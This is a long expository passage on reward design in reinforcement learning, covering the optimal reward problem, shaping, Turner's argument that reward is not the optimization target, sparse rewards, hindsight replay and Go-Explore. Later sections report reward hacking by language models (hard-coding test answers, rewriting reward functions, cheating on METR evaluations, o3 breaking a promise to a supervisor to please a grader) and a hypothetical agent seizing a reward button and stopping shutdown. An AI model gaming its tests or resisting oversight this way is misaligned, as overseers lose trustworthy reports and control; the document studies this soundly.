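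An agent with d = 3 looks further ahead but does worse. In cell 3, it calculates that stepping right earns 2 and ends the episode, while stepping left and then right twice is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52. It therefore steps left, faces the same choice two steps later, and never takes the step right that would end the episode. It scores zero, although the short-sighted agent gets the best possible score with the same reward in the same corridor.

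### Rewards for drinking and for opening boxes

In Singh, Lewis and Barto's first experiment, an agent moved around a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one run to the next. The task score counted only eating, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst, and ran a Q-learner for 75,000 steps with each.

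The best reward penalized the agent 0.05 for a step on which it was both hungry and thirsty and 0.01 for a step on which it was only hungry, so thirst added 0.04 to the penalty. Every candidate that beat the objective penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Under some of the other rewards, the agent was much less thirsty but had too little time left to eat.

The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes in two of the grid's four corners. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. A closed box contains food, but the food disappears once the box is fully open, so the agent has to open the box and eat on the next step. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The task score is the amount of food eaten.

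The agent was again a Q-learner, with a table of estimates that started near zero and a discount of 0.99. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards that depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, but not on its location. For each reward they tested several learning rates and rates of random action and kept the best result, so badly chosen settings are unlikely to explain why the objective did worse as a reward.

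The experiment had two versions. In one, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the lifetime was 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its score. The table gives the best reward in each version and the best form of the objective, which may use only two values, one for having just eaten and one for everything else.

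| State of the agent and the boxes | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best version of the objective | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best version of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
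| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent opens it, so the third and fourth rows are in effect rewards for opening boxes, even though opening a box doesn't itself feed the agent. When food was available throughout, the best reward gave 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box. When food came late, opening a box only reduced the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01, but that was enough to make the agent practice on empty boxes. Eating earned the highest reward in both versions.

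The practice helped once food appeared. The agent with the best reward already knew how to reach the boxes and open them, and it then ate at a nearly constant rate. The agent with the objective as its reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food. The agent with the best reward also settled into going back and forth between the boxes, while the other mostly waited beside one. Going back and forth yields more food because getting to the other box takes less time on average than waiting for an open box to close.

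Some of the benefit of choosing a reward by its results came without departing from the objective. Because the boxes task never ends, the two-valued versions of the objective are all equivalent, yet they trained very different agents. The best version had a small penalty for hungry steps, which makes actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores. A version with a positive reward for eating and zero for everything else did far worse than the best reward overall, probably because it didn't encourage exploration in this way. A reward distance treats these versions as identical, so it misses a difference that shows up when the trained agents are compared.

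The experiment shows that a reward for something useless in itself can beat a carefully tuned version of the objective. It doesn't show how common this is, because there were only six possible layouts, and Singh and colleagues chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile.

### A best reward that reverses the designer's preference

Sorg (2011) found a more extreme case in his thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*. A six-by-six grid has an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. The designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Eating worms is easy to learn, since the agent only has to find them and stay there. To eat a fish, the agent must pick up a worm, carry it around several barriers without eating it, and use it as bait. Sorg searched for the best reward for a Q-learner at lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments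 of 1,000.

The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For shorter lifetimes, the best reward function gave a small reward for worms and none for fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would die before the effort became worthwhile, and the best reward function gave a large reward for worms and a large penalty for fish. From 26,000 steps on, it gave a large reward for fish and a large penalty for worms, which stopped the agent from eating its bait on the way. When Sorg instead used the designer's own values, shifted by the constant that worked best, the agent did not switch to fishing until the lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

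A supporter of the fidelity standard would reject the reward for middling lifetimes because it gives more for a worm than for a fish, while the designer thinks a fish is worth 25 worms. If the agent lived longer than planned, it would keep avoiding fish. On the results standard, the reward is right for the lifetime it was chosen for, and a longer lifetime needs a different one. At lifetimes below 26,000 steps, including these, the best reward beat the designer's values only slightly, because agents trained on either mostly ate worms. The large gains came at longer lifetimes, where the best reward favored fish over worms by a wider margin than the designer's values did.

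### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In these experiments, using the designer's objective as the reward worked less well because the agent had too little time to learn from it. Sorg and colleagues propose that, more generally, a different reward helps by making up for something the agent cannot do. They state the idea using six types of agent. Each is the best agent, judged by the designer's objective, that a designer could build with a certain amount of freedom.

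| | Settings the designer already prefers | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective as the reward | A | B | C |
| Best available reward | D | E | F |

The settings include everything but the reward, such as how far ahead the agent plans or how fast it learns. Each move right or down the table gives the designer more options, so it cannot lower the score. The gap between B and C is what the designer loses to limited computing power and imperfect algorithms. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E scores strictly higher than B in many environments, so a better reward would recover part of that loss.

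They also conjecture that an unlimited agent needs no such help, so that C and F score the same. (The paper prints E and F here, but its reasoning fits C and F, and Sorg compares those two types in his thesis.) If the agent has no limits, the designer can choose among all possible rules for turning histories into actions. One of those rules scores at least as high as any other, so no reward can improve on it.

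Nobody can search all the settings available to a designer, so the experiments compare A with D instead. Each involves looking for a reward that helps an agent with a known limit. The first experiment used the bird from the first section, with the worm in plain view, and limited how far ahead it could plan. For each planning depth from 0 to 9 steps, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty, using runs of 10,000 steps. They then tested that combination over 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials.

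At depth 0 the bird ignores rewards and moves at random, so changing the reward makes no difference. At depth 8 it can see a path to the worm from anywhere, so no reward beat the objective. The advantage of a different reward peaks between these extremes. A bird that plans four steps ahead often has no worm within range, and the objective then gives it no reason to prefer one move to another. The novelty reward keeps it moving to places it has not visited lately until the worm comes into range. At some depths the better reward helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other limits, with little benefit for agents that can do almost nothing or almost everything and the most benefit for those in between.

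When the worm is hidden, planning further ahead no longer helps, because the bird's model of the world is wrong. With the objective as the reward, Singh and colleagues counted 1.09 worms eaten in the first 10,000 steps. Combined with the tiny long-run rate given in the first section, this means the bird ate about one worm and then almost nothing for the rest of its life.

The novelty term in the best reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. It is 0 for an action the bird has just taken and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. Every action becomes novel again after a while, so the bird keeps searching all its life. Potential shaping could not have this effect, because returning to the empty cell would remain the best policy under the bird's faulty model.

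Two further experiments tested whether a reward chosen for one environment would work in another. In the first, a dark room lay between the bird and the worm, and the bird could not tell the room's two cells apart. With the objective as its reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. In the second, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model ignored the link between the worm's position and the wind. In both worlds, the bird could avoid the problem by taking a detour. The candidate rewards combined eating, a bonus for rarely tried actions and a term for how badly the bird's model had been predicting. The best ones heavily penalized bad predictions.

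| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found in the same world | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Best reward found in the other world | 0.0896 | 0.0782 |
| One reward with rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| For comparison, the best agent that always takes the detour | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

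Swapping the rewards between the two worlds barely reduced performance. The rewards transferred because they addressed a weakness of the agent rather than anything particular to the dark room or the fan. This is good evidence that the reward made up for a limit of the agent, though the two worlds are very similar and the agent was the same in both.

Sorg and colleagues built all of these worlds themselves, so they also tried Acrobot, a standard test in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until the tip rises above a line. The objective gives −1 for every step until the agent succeeds. They varied the resolution of the grid on which the learner approximated its estimates. The best reward was the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it beat the objective at every resolution except the coarsest. From many starting points, changing the reward helped more than finding the best resolution would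 have. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing E with B.

The height reward is flawed because an agent skilled enough to hold the tip just below the line would collect reward forever by never finishing. The reward worked because this learner was not that skilled, much as the bonus for stepping right worked for the short-sighted agent in the corridor.

Sorg and colleagues conclude from this work that, because agents usually have limits, designers should often give them goals that differ from the designers' own and suit those limits. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006) made a similar argument about people. They reasoned that a person who fully understood the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by just trying to have as many descendants as possible. People don't understand the world that well, so it helps that they also value food and sex for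 their own sake. Sorg gives a similar explanation for why many people fear even harmless snakes. People are bad at telling which snakes are dangerous, and finding out by experience can be fatal.

### Whether shaping would be enough

Knox and colleagues hold that help of this kind belongs outside the true reward, for instance in a shaping term. Shaping helps some limited agents. With the distance potential, even an agent that looks one step ahead walks straight down the corridor, as does a more far-sighted one.

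Sorg used the board game Othello to test whether shaping is always enough. His agent chose moves by sampling possible continuations of the game, up to a fixed number of moves ahead. He compared shaping rewards, which could depend only on the position where a sampled continuation ended, with rewards that could also depend on the positions along the way. The agent did better with the second kind when it looked 16 moves ahead. There was little difference at 2 moves, where Sorg had expected none, and no difference at 32. Shaping is therefore not always the best a designer can do, but the experiment gives no reason to think it usually falls far short.

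A designer who isn't restricted to shaping can make the reward as different from the objective as they like. For any policy, they can in effect turn the reward into a list of instructions by giving the agent 0 for the action the policy would choose and −1 for every other action. Following the policy is then optimal in every environment, and an agent that looks one step ahead will follow it immediately. Sorg proves a similar result for a planner that chooses its actions with some randomness, showing that for any policy, some reward makes the planner follow it. With enough candidate rewards, searching for the best reward is therefore as general as searching for the best behavior directly.

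This runs against the textbook rule, which Knox and colleagues share, of keeping the "how" out of a reward. Andrew Barto, who co-wrote one such textbook with Richard Sutton, also worked on the boxes experiment. Singh and colleagues still consider the rule good advice for anyone writing a reward by hand, since agents often collect rewards for subgoals without ever reaching the goal. But they argue that rewards with some of the "how" built in can work very well, and that an extensive search can find them. Sorg adds that the choice involves a trade-off. A reward that specifies only the goal leaves the agent to work out how to reach it, so the behavior adapts when the environment changes. A reward that gives instructions works even for an agent that can hardly plan, but the instructions don't adapt.

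### The cost of the search

Finding the best of 54,000 rewards takes a lot of computing, which might have been better spent on the agent. Bratman and colleagues call it weak mitigation when a better reward than the objective exists, however much computing it takes to find. Strong mitigation means that an agent that spends part of its computing time looking for a better reward outperforms one that spends the same total time pursuing the objective directly.

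Researchers tested this with agents that adjusted their own rewards while acting. In a small foraging world, these agents did better when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it was better to use the designer's objective and plan further ahead. In Othello, adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per move at the most demanding setting. But given equal time per move, agents that adjusted their rewards did better against a fixed opponent than agents that didn't, on both a six-by-six board and the standard one.

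Searching for a reward was not always worthwhile. In a simulated taxi task, one method learned to choose a reward according to the situation. It did well under short time limits when the agent had a correct model of the task, but poorly when the agent had to learn the model as it went along, perhaps because the agent kept changing while the method was trying to learn how it responded. Bratman and colleagues add that even a search that takes a lot of computation can be worthwhile if the agent uses the reward for long enough afterwards. The same consideration applies to modern methods that train policies on many candidate rewards and compare them.

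### The need for a task score

The optimal reward problem starts from a given task score, F, and a fidelity supporter can object that specifying F is the hard part. If F leaves out something the designer cares about, the search will find the best reward for the wrong goal. Sorg acknowledges this with the example of a driving agent that earns reward for reaching its destination and loses it for crashing, and that drives on the shoulder because nobody told it not to. He sets the problem aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which credits the work of Sorg and of Singh and colleagues, likewise distinguishes a designer, Alice, from a learning agent, Bob, and addresses what a task is before turning to rewards.

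The reply is that the fidelity standard needs the objective just as much, since nobody can measure a reward's distance from an objective they don't have. Finding a score is a problem for both standards, but the optimal reward problem requires less of the score, which only has to rate a lifetime of behavior once it is over. A score can do that well even if no agent could learn from it.

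## The view that reward is a training signal and not a statement of goals

The bird of Sorg and colleagues planned toward whatever its reward function rated highly, so a designer who changed the reward changed the bird's goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning don't generally work like this. Reward changes these agents during training, but they need not know about it or want it. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment.

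### What the reward does in one update

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without the table of estimates that a Q-learner keeps. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the policy's weights θ after an action by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to action a, which it took in state s. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. G is the return that followed the action, and α is the learning rate.

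Suppose the corridor agent has a single weight θ for cell 3 and steps right from there with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). For a step right, the gradient is 1 − p. At θ = 0 the agent is equally likely to go either way. It steps right, reaches cell 4 and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, θ rises to 0.25 and p to 0.56. A reward of 2 would have raised p to 0.62, as would a reward of 1 with twice the learning rate.

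The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. It isn't an input to the policy, and the finished policy contains θ but no record of the rewards the agent received. If somebody deleted the reward function after training, or moved the reward to cell 0, the agent would still walk to cell 4.

The updates do amount to a search for reward, though. If a step right earns r_R, a step left earns r_L and the episode then ends, the average update is

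α · p(1 − p) · (r_R − r_L),

which is α times the slope of the expected reward. Training therefore pushes the policy toward higher reward even when nothing in the policy refers to reward. Turner and the critics disagree about how much this push reveals about what the finished agent pursues.

### Turner's two claims

Turner first claims that treating a reward function as a utility function is a category mistake. A utility function rates outcomes, while a reward function determines how training changes a network. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, since a number can express a designer's preference and still act only as a multiplier in training.

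Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, but in November 2022 withdrew this as a general description of policy gradients. The gradient changes the weights in whatever way makes the action more likely, which can mean weakening a part of the network that was suppressing it. In the revised essay, Turner writes that rewards "chisel" patterns of thinking into the agent.

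The second claim is that trained agents will not mainly want reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press causes an update that strengthens whatever helps the robot recognize trash and pick it up. Later the robot works out that the button causes the updates. It has no habit of acting for the sake of the button, and if it wants the trash put away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to want button presses and less trash would get put away. By contrast, *Reward button alignment* describes an agent that does want the presses and would try to seize the button and stop people from turning it off.

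Given enough exploration, Q-learning and some other algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that a person who learned this way would become a drug addict, because they would eventually try the drug and the algorithm would pass its high reward back to every earlier state. Real agents can't try everything, and one that attempted to would soon destroy itself.

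### Utility and reward

Turner credits part of the argument to an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, which distinguishes being optimized for something from optimizing for it. People have optimized bottle caps to seal bottles, but a bottle cap doesn't optimize for anything. Evolution optimized humans for reproduction, yet humans mostly pursue other things. The essay uses "utility" for the objective that a trained policy pursues, if it has one. If the exits where an agent earns reward are always red, the agent may be pursuing exits or red things, and the reward doesn't determine which.

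The earlier essay still treats reward as the objective of the training process. Turner rejects even that and calls reward a reinforcement schedule. Chris van Merwijk, who worked on the ideas behind the earlier essay, considers this a difference in terminology because, he says, everyone involved understood that reward works by reinforcing what is already in the agent.

Joar Skalse worked on those ideas too, and later on the STARC distances. STARC's limit on regret holds whatever the policy is pursuing, but only in the environment used to calculate the distance. Turner's question about what the agent has learned to pursue matters most when the environment changes, which the limit doesn't cover.

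The question of what an agent wants also separates this view from the results standard. In the optimal reward problem, two agents with the same task score are equally good. Two robots that put away every piece of trash would get the same score even if one wanted a clean room and the other wanted the button pressed, but they would behave differently once they could reach the button.

Turner advises designers to think about what a reward will build into the agent instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that the content of the reward still matters because agents that earn reward for lying will tend to be less honest. Turner accepted this but doubted that anyone could tell whether subtler improvements to a reward also improve the agent. The fidelity standard therefore has a smaller role, since a perfect match between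 reward and objective does not ensure that the agent adopts the objective, though a mismatch is still a warning about what training may reinforce.

### Whether training selects for agents that want reward

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the main objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that gradient descent selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Once an agent understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to get more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should favor the reward-seeking policy.

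The essay responds to such arguments by arguing that selecting for a result doesn't guarantee an agent that wants it, as human evolution shows. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, training selects just as strongly for reaching the goal as for wanting reward.

Christiano replied that this works only if reward and task completion match perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an agent trained on human ratings, which can almost always score slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion coincide in the early examples, the agent may come to want task completion, and by the time it could discover the difference, it may be capable enough to avoid the experiences that would change its goals.

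Exploration also matters in Wei Dai's example of an agent that receives its reward as an observation and becomes curious about whether to increase it. A small change toward "yes" would raise its reward, so training should make that change. Quintin Pope replied that a policy gradient can't reinforce an answer the agent has never tried. He is right about the plain algorithm, apart from side effects of other updates, but this limit offers little protection if the agent needs to try the idea only once or twice. Finnveden's case seems harder for Turner to answer, because ratings and intentions differ a little on most tasks, which gives the agent many chances to find the difference.

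### Agents that do use reward

Turner grants that reward is the goal of some agents. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that explicitly chooses actions to maximize reward, but Turner considers it irrelevant to systems that people will actually train. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes more practical examples. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. AlphaGo chose moves by searching ahead for positions with the best estimated chance of winning. Both systems select for reward while in use, so an error in the reward directly affects what they do.

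Many planning agents fall between these cases and Turner's. *Reward Function Design* points out that actor-critic agents generally check their plans against a learned estimate of value rather than the reward function itself. Training makes the estimate resemble the reward, but the two can diverge in unfamiliar situations, and inventive plans are likely to lead to such situations.

The writer Gwern argued in the same online discussion that the essay's claim fails even for policy gradients. His example is a task with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE while the left lever is rewarded, learns to pull that lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one, as Turner would expect. A recurrent network, which has a memory, behaves differently if it is trained on a version of the task where the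 reward sometimes moves and receives its past rewards as input. After the reward moves, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, although its weights no longer change. It has in effect learned a model of the levers, even though REINFORCE itself has none.

The example shows that policy-gradient training can produce more than fixed habits. It is less clear whether the recurrent network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because its whole task is to pull the rewarded lever, so the task and the reward never conflict.

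### Predictions about a trained agent

A high score in training can't settle the dispute. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris note that people have predicted agents that want reward, agents with a mixture of context-dependent habits, and agents with almost arbitrary long-term goals. All three could behave in ways that training rewards. Predictions about their behavior differ when reward is separated from the things that used to accompany it.

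| Test after training | An agent that pursues reward | An agent with other goals or habits |
|---|---|---|
| It can have the reward without the task or the task without the reward | Takes the reward | Does the task |
| It gains access to the reward button | Presses it | Leaves it alone or guards it |
| It learns that the reward now goes to different behavior | Switches | Carries on |

The second row includes guarding because, as Pope remarked, an agent with other goals might take control of the button to stop anyone from changing those goals. Taking control of the button is therefore weaker evidence than pressing it.

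### Language models that reason about their graders

Language models often cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into the code. Many readers took this as proof that Turner was wrong. Turner later replied that people use "reward hacking" both for gaming the specification, where a model finds an unintended way to pass the tests, and for optimizing reward, where the model's goal is a high reward signal and it might, for example, overwrite the function that computes it. Turner's essay was about the second. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model toward rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

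A model may write about getting a higher reward even if reward is not its final goal. It may be using "reward" loosely, repeating text about AI from its training data, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

Turner conceded that the 2022 essay was wrong to assume that an agent would learn about reward only after it had acquired other goals. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one. To count against this prediction, a model would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also try to influence the reward signal. The 2022 definition required only that a model choose reward over the task, so a model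 could meet that definition without counting against the prediction.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a version of the third test in the table. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and further trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

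| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents described the preferences of the grader and the leadership but never how a model behaved, so the copies had no example behavior to imitate. A further experiment used harmless choices of programming style and added users and a fictional European law as rival authorities. Over the course of training, the models' choices increasingly matched the grader's preferences, while their choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so a general rise in obedience is an unlikely explanation.

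Højmark and colleagues also tested the model gpt-oss-120b before and after Redwood Research, a safety organization, trained it to cheat on programming tests. Reversing the documents changed how often the model used the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 after it. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the change grew from 2 points to 15.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce more than fixed habits, but it comes from short tasks, and the trend over training comes from a single run. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The late model also passes part of Turner's first test. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished. But it didn't tamper with the reward, and Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish models that pursue approval for its own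 sake from models that use it to protect another goal.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) comes closer to making a model choose directly between the task and the reward. The instructions ask for one kind of number, and a hint indicates that the grader rewards another. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even after emphatic instructions not to, so simple confusion is an unlikely explanation. But the post concludes that nobody can tell whether this model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. OpenAI reports that by the end of this training, the model's reasoning had become so elaborate that it was sometimes hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

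Models may also pursue reward in some settings but not others. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the blogger Nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex persists even when new information makes it pointless, while flexible pursuit changes with the information. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in tests by the evaluation organization METR that METR could not give it a meaningful score, yet Nostalgebraist hardly ever sees it cheat in daily programming work. Its faults there, such as repeating stock phrases after a user objects to them, look like reflexes. A co-author of the Højmark study replied that models regularly cheat for other users and adapt to what they think a grader wants. Nostalgebraist agreed that models adapt, but maintained that this depends on the setting and that the everyday faults are a separate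 phenomenon.

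## Success-only rewards that state the task exactly but do not train it

A reward can influence what an agent pursues only through updates, and some rewards produce no useful updates. These are usually sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere and typically give 1 for completing the task. If the designer wants only that the task be completed, such a reward matches the objective exactly. But an agent that never completes the task receives the same reward whatever it does, so the reward favors no action over any other.

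How learning stalls depends on the learning algorithm. REINFORCE multiplies its update by the return, so a return of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. A Q-learner that starts with all its estimates at zero keeps them at zero. Some designers instead give a reward of −1 for every step until the agent succeeds. At first this encourages the agent to explore. But if the agent never succeeds, all the estimates approach the same value (−50 when the discount is 0.98) and again provide no basis for choosing one action over another.

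### How often a beginner succeeds

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and only one sequence counts as success. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ attempts on average, or about once in a million. Suppose the agent learns by REINFORCE, with a separate weight for each choice and the learning rate of 0.5 used earlier. Its first success raises the probability of each correct choice from 0.5 to 0.56. That makes the whole sequence about ten times as likely, and a second success raises the success rate to about once in 17,000 attempts. On average, roughly nine tenths of the attempts the agent needs to learn the task come before its first success.

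A sparse reward can still work when the goal is many steps away. An agent that moves at random takes 20 steps on average to reach cell 4 in the five-cell corridor, and would take 420 on average to cross a corridor 20 steps long. A wrong step in a corridor sets the agent back only a step or so, whereas one wrong choice in the sequence makes the whole attempt fail.

Language models face the same problem in a different form. Many developers train them with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same problem. As Tan (2026) explains in a thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the method samples a group of K answers and gives each one an advantage,

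Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/(σ + ε).

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If all the answers fail, every rᵢ equals μ and every advantage is zero. The same happens if they all succeed. When each answer is right with probability p, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

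1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes eight answers at a time, only 0.8% of its groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, so about 99% give no signal. A batch of 16 such problems has a 12% chance of containing any correct answers. With the same reward and algorithm, a model that solves the problem half the time gets a signal from 99% of its groups.

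Groups that contain both successes and failures are rare, but they produce a strong update. One success among eight gets an advantage of about 2.6, while each failure gets −0.4. A designer can also use larger groups, but the model would have to write about 700 answers to the hard problem for an even chance of one success. Some versions of the method discard groups in which all rewards are equal, which avoids an empty update but doesn't recover the compute used to write the answers.

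### Learning from failures in hindsight

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment based on this kind of arithmetic. The agent sees a row of n bits and a target row, both chosen at random, and each action flips one bit. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until the row matches the target, and an episode lasts n steps. An agent that flips bits at random sees at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible rows per episode, so its chance of success is at most 1 in 585 with 13 bits and 1 in 27 billion with 40.

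A deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learner that uses a neural network for its estimates, solved the task with up to 13 bits. After Andrychowicz and colleagues added hindsight replay, it solved the task with up to 50 bits.

Hindsight replay relabels a failed episode as a success at reaching a different target. The network receives the target as an input, so it can learn to reach many targets. Suppose the target is 1111 and the agent ends at 0110. The learner stores the episode as it happened, with a penalty for every step, and then stores a second copy with 0110 as the target. It recalculates the rewards for that copy, so the last step no longer carries a penalty. The copy is valid because changing the target doesn't change what flipping a bit does. The network learns from many such copies to reach the rows it happens to land on, and it generalizes to targets it has never reached.

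It seems fairer to call this a change to the learner than a change to the reward, because the rule for calculating rewards and the best way to reach the real target both stay the same. This is open to argument, since half of the stored data now rewards the agent for reaching targets nobody asked for. The designer also has to supply a way to find, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies.

Rarity of success doesn't explain all the failures. When *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) repeated the comparison, a DQN without hindsight learned nothing even with eight bits, where random flipping can succeed in as many as one episode in 28. A policy-gradient learner without hindsight did learn with eight bits, though slowly. With 16 bits, both learners failed without hindsight and succeeded with it.

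Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. DDPG, an actor-critic method, solved none of the three tasks on its own. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states led to some progress on sliding. With hindsight experience replay, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. It also did much better when the target was the same in every episode, so the method helps even when the designer cares about only one goal. The lifting policy then worked on a physical robot in two trials out of five, and in all five after retraining with noise in the observed positions.

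At first, policies learned the lifting task only when half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. The team later found that placing some targets on the table also worked. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) did not start episodes with the box in the gripper, and hindsight replay alone failed every time. Adding demonstrations solved the task with the same sparse reward.

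### Montezuma's Revenge

For years the standard example of a sparse reward was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores the rooms of a pyramid. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to score the first points the player has to go down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, go down another ladder, jump to avoid an enemy and climb a third ladder to a key. A DQN that explored by making occasional random moves still scored 0 after 200 million frames. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) reported that no deep reinforcement learning method had produced a successful policy for the game.

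Novelty bonuses, which the next section covers, produced the first real progress. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that the best of these methods had reached an average of about 11,500 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that exploring agents were failing because they forgot how to get back to promising places, and because their random exploratory moves took them off the route when they tried to return. The team's algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns there by restoring a saved state of the simulator, tries random actions and adds any new places to the archive. It shrinks the screen image so that similar frames count as the same place. In a second phase, a learner trains on the best routes until it can follow them despite random disturbances.

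Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points. When its archive also recorded the room, the player's position, the level and the keys held, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Both versions used the game's own score, so the improvement came from better search.

The team then tested a simulated robot that received a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, received no reward in a billion frames. Neither did a learner with a bonus for rarely visited states, although it had the same information about the task as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials. However, Go-Explore had the large advantage of being able to restore the simulator to a saved state. A physical robot cannot be restored this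 way, so the team also developed a version that returns to earlier states by following a learned policy.

Researchers still use the first room of Montezuma's Revenge as a test. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its agent 100 points for the key and 300 for opening a door. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had a coding agent write programs to play 57 Atari games without training a network. One unattended run scored 400 on Montezuma's Revenge, the value of the key and one door, by playing back 86 preset blocks of moves while barely reacting to the screen.

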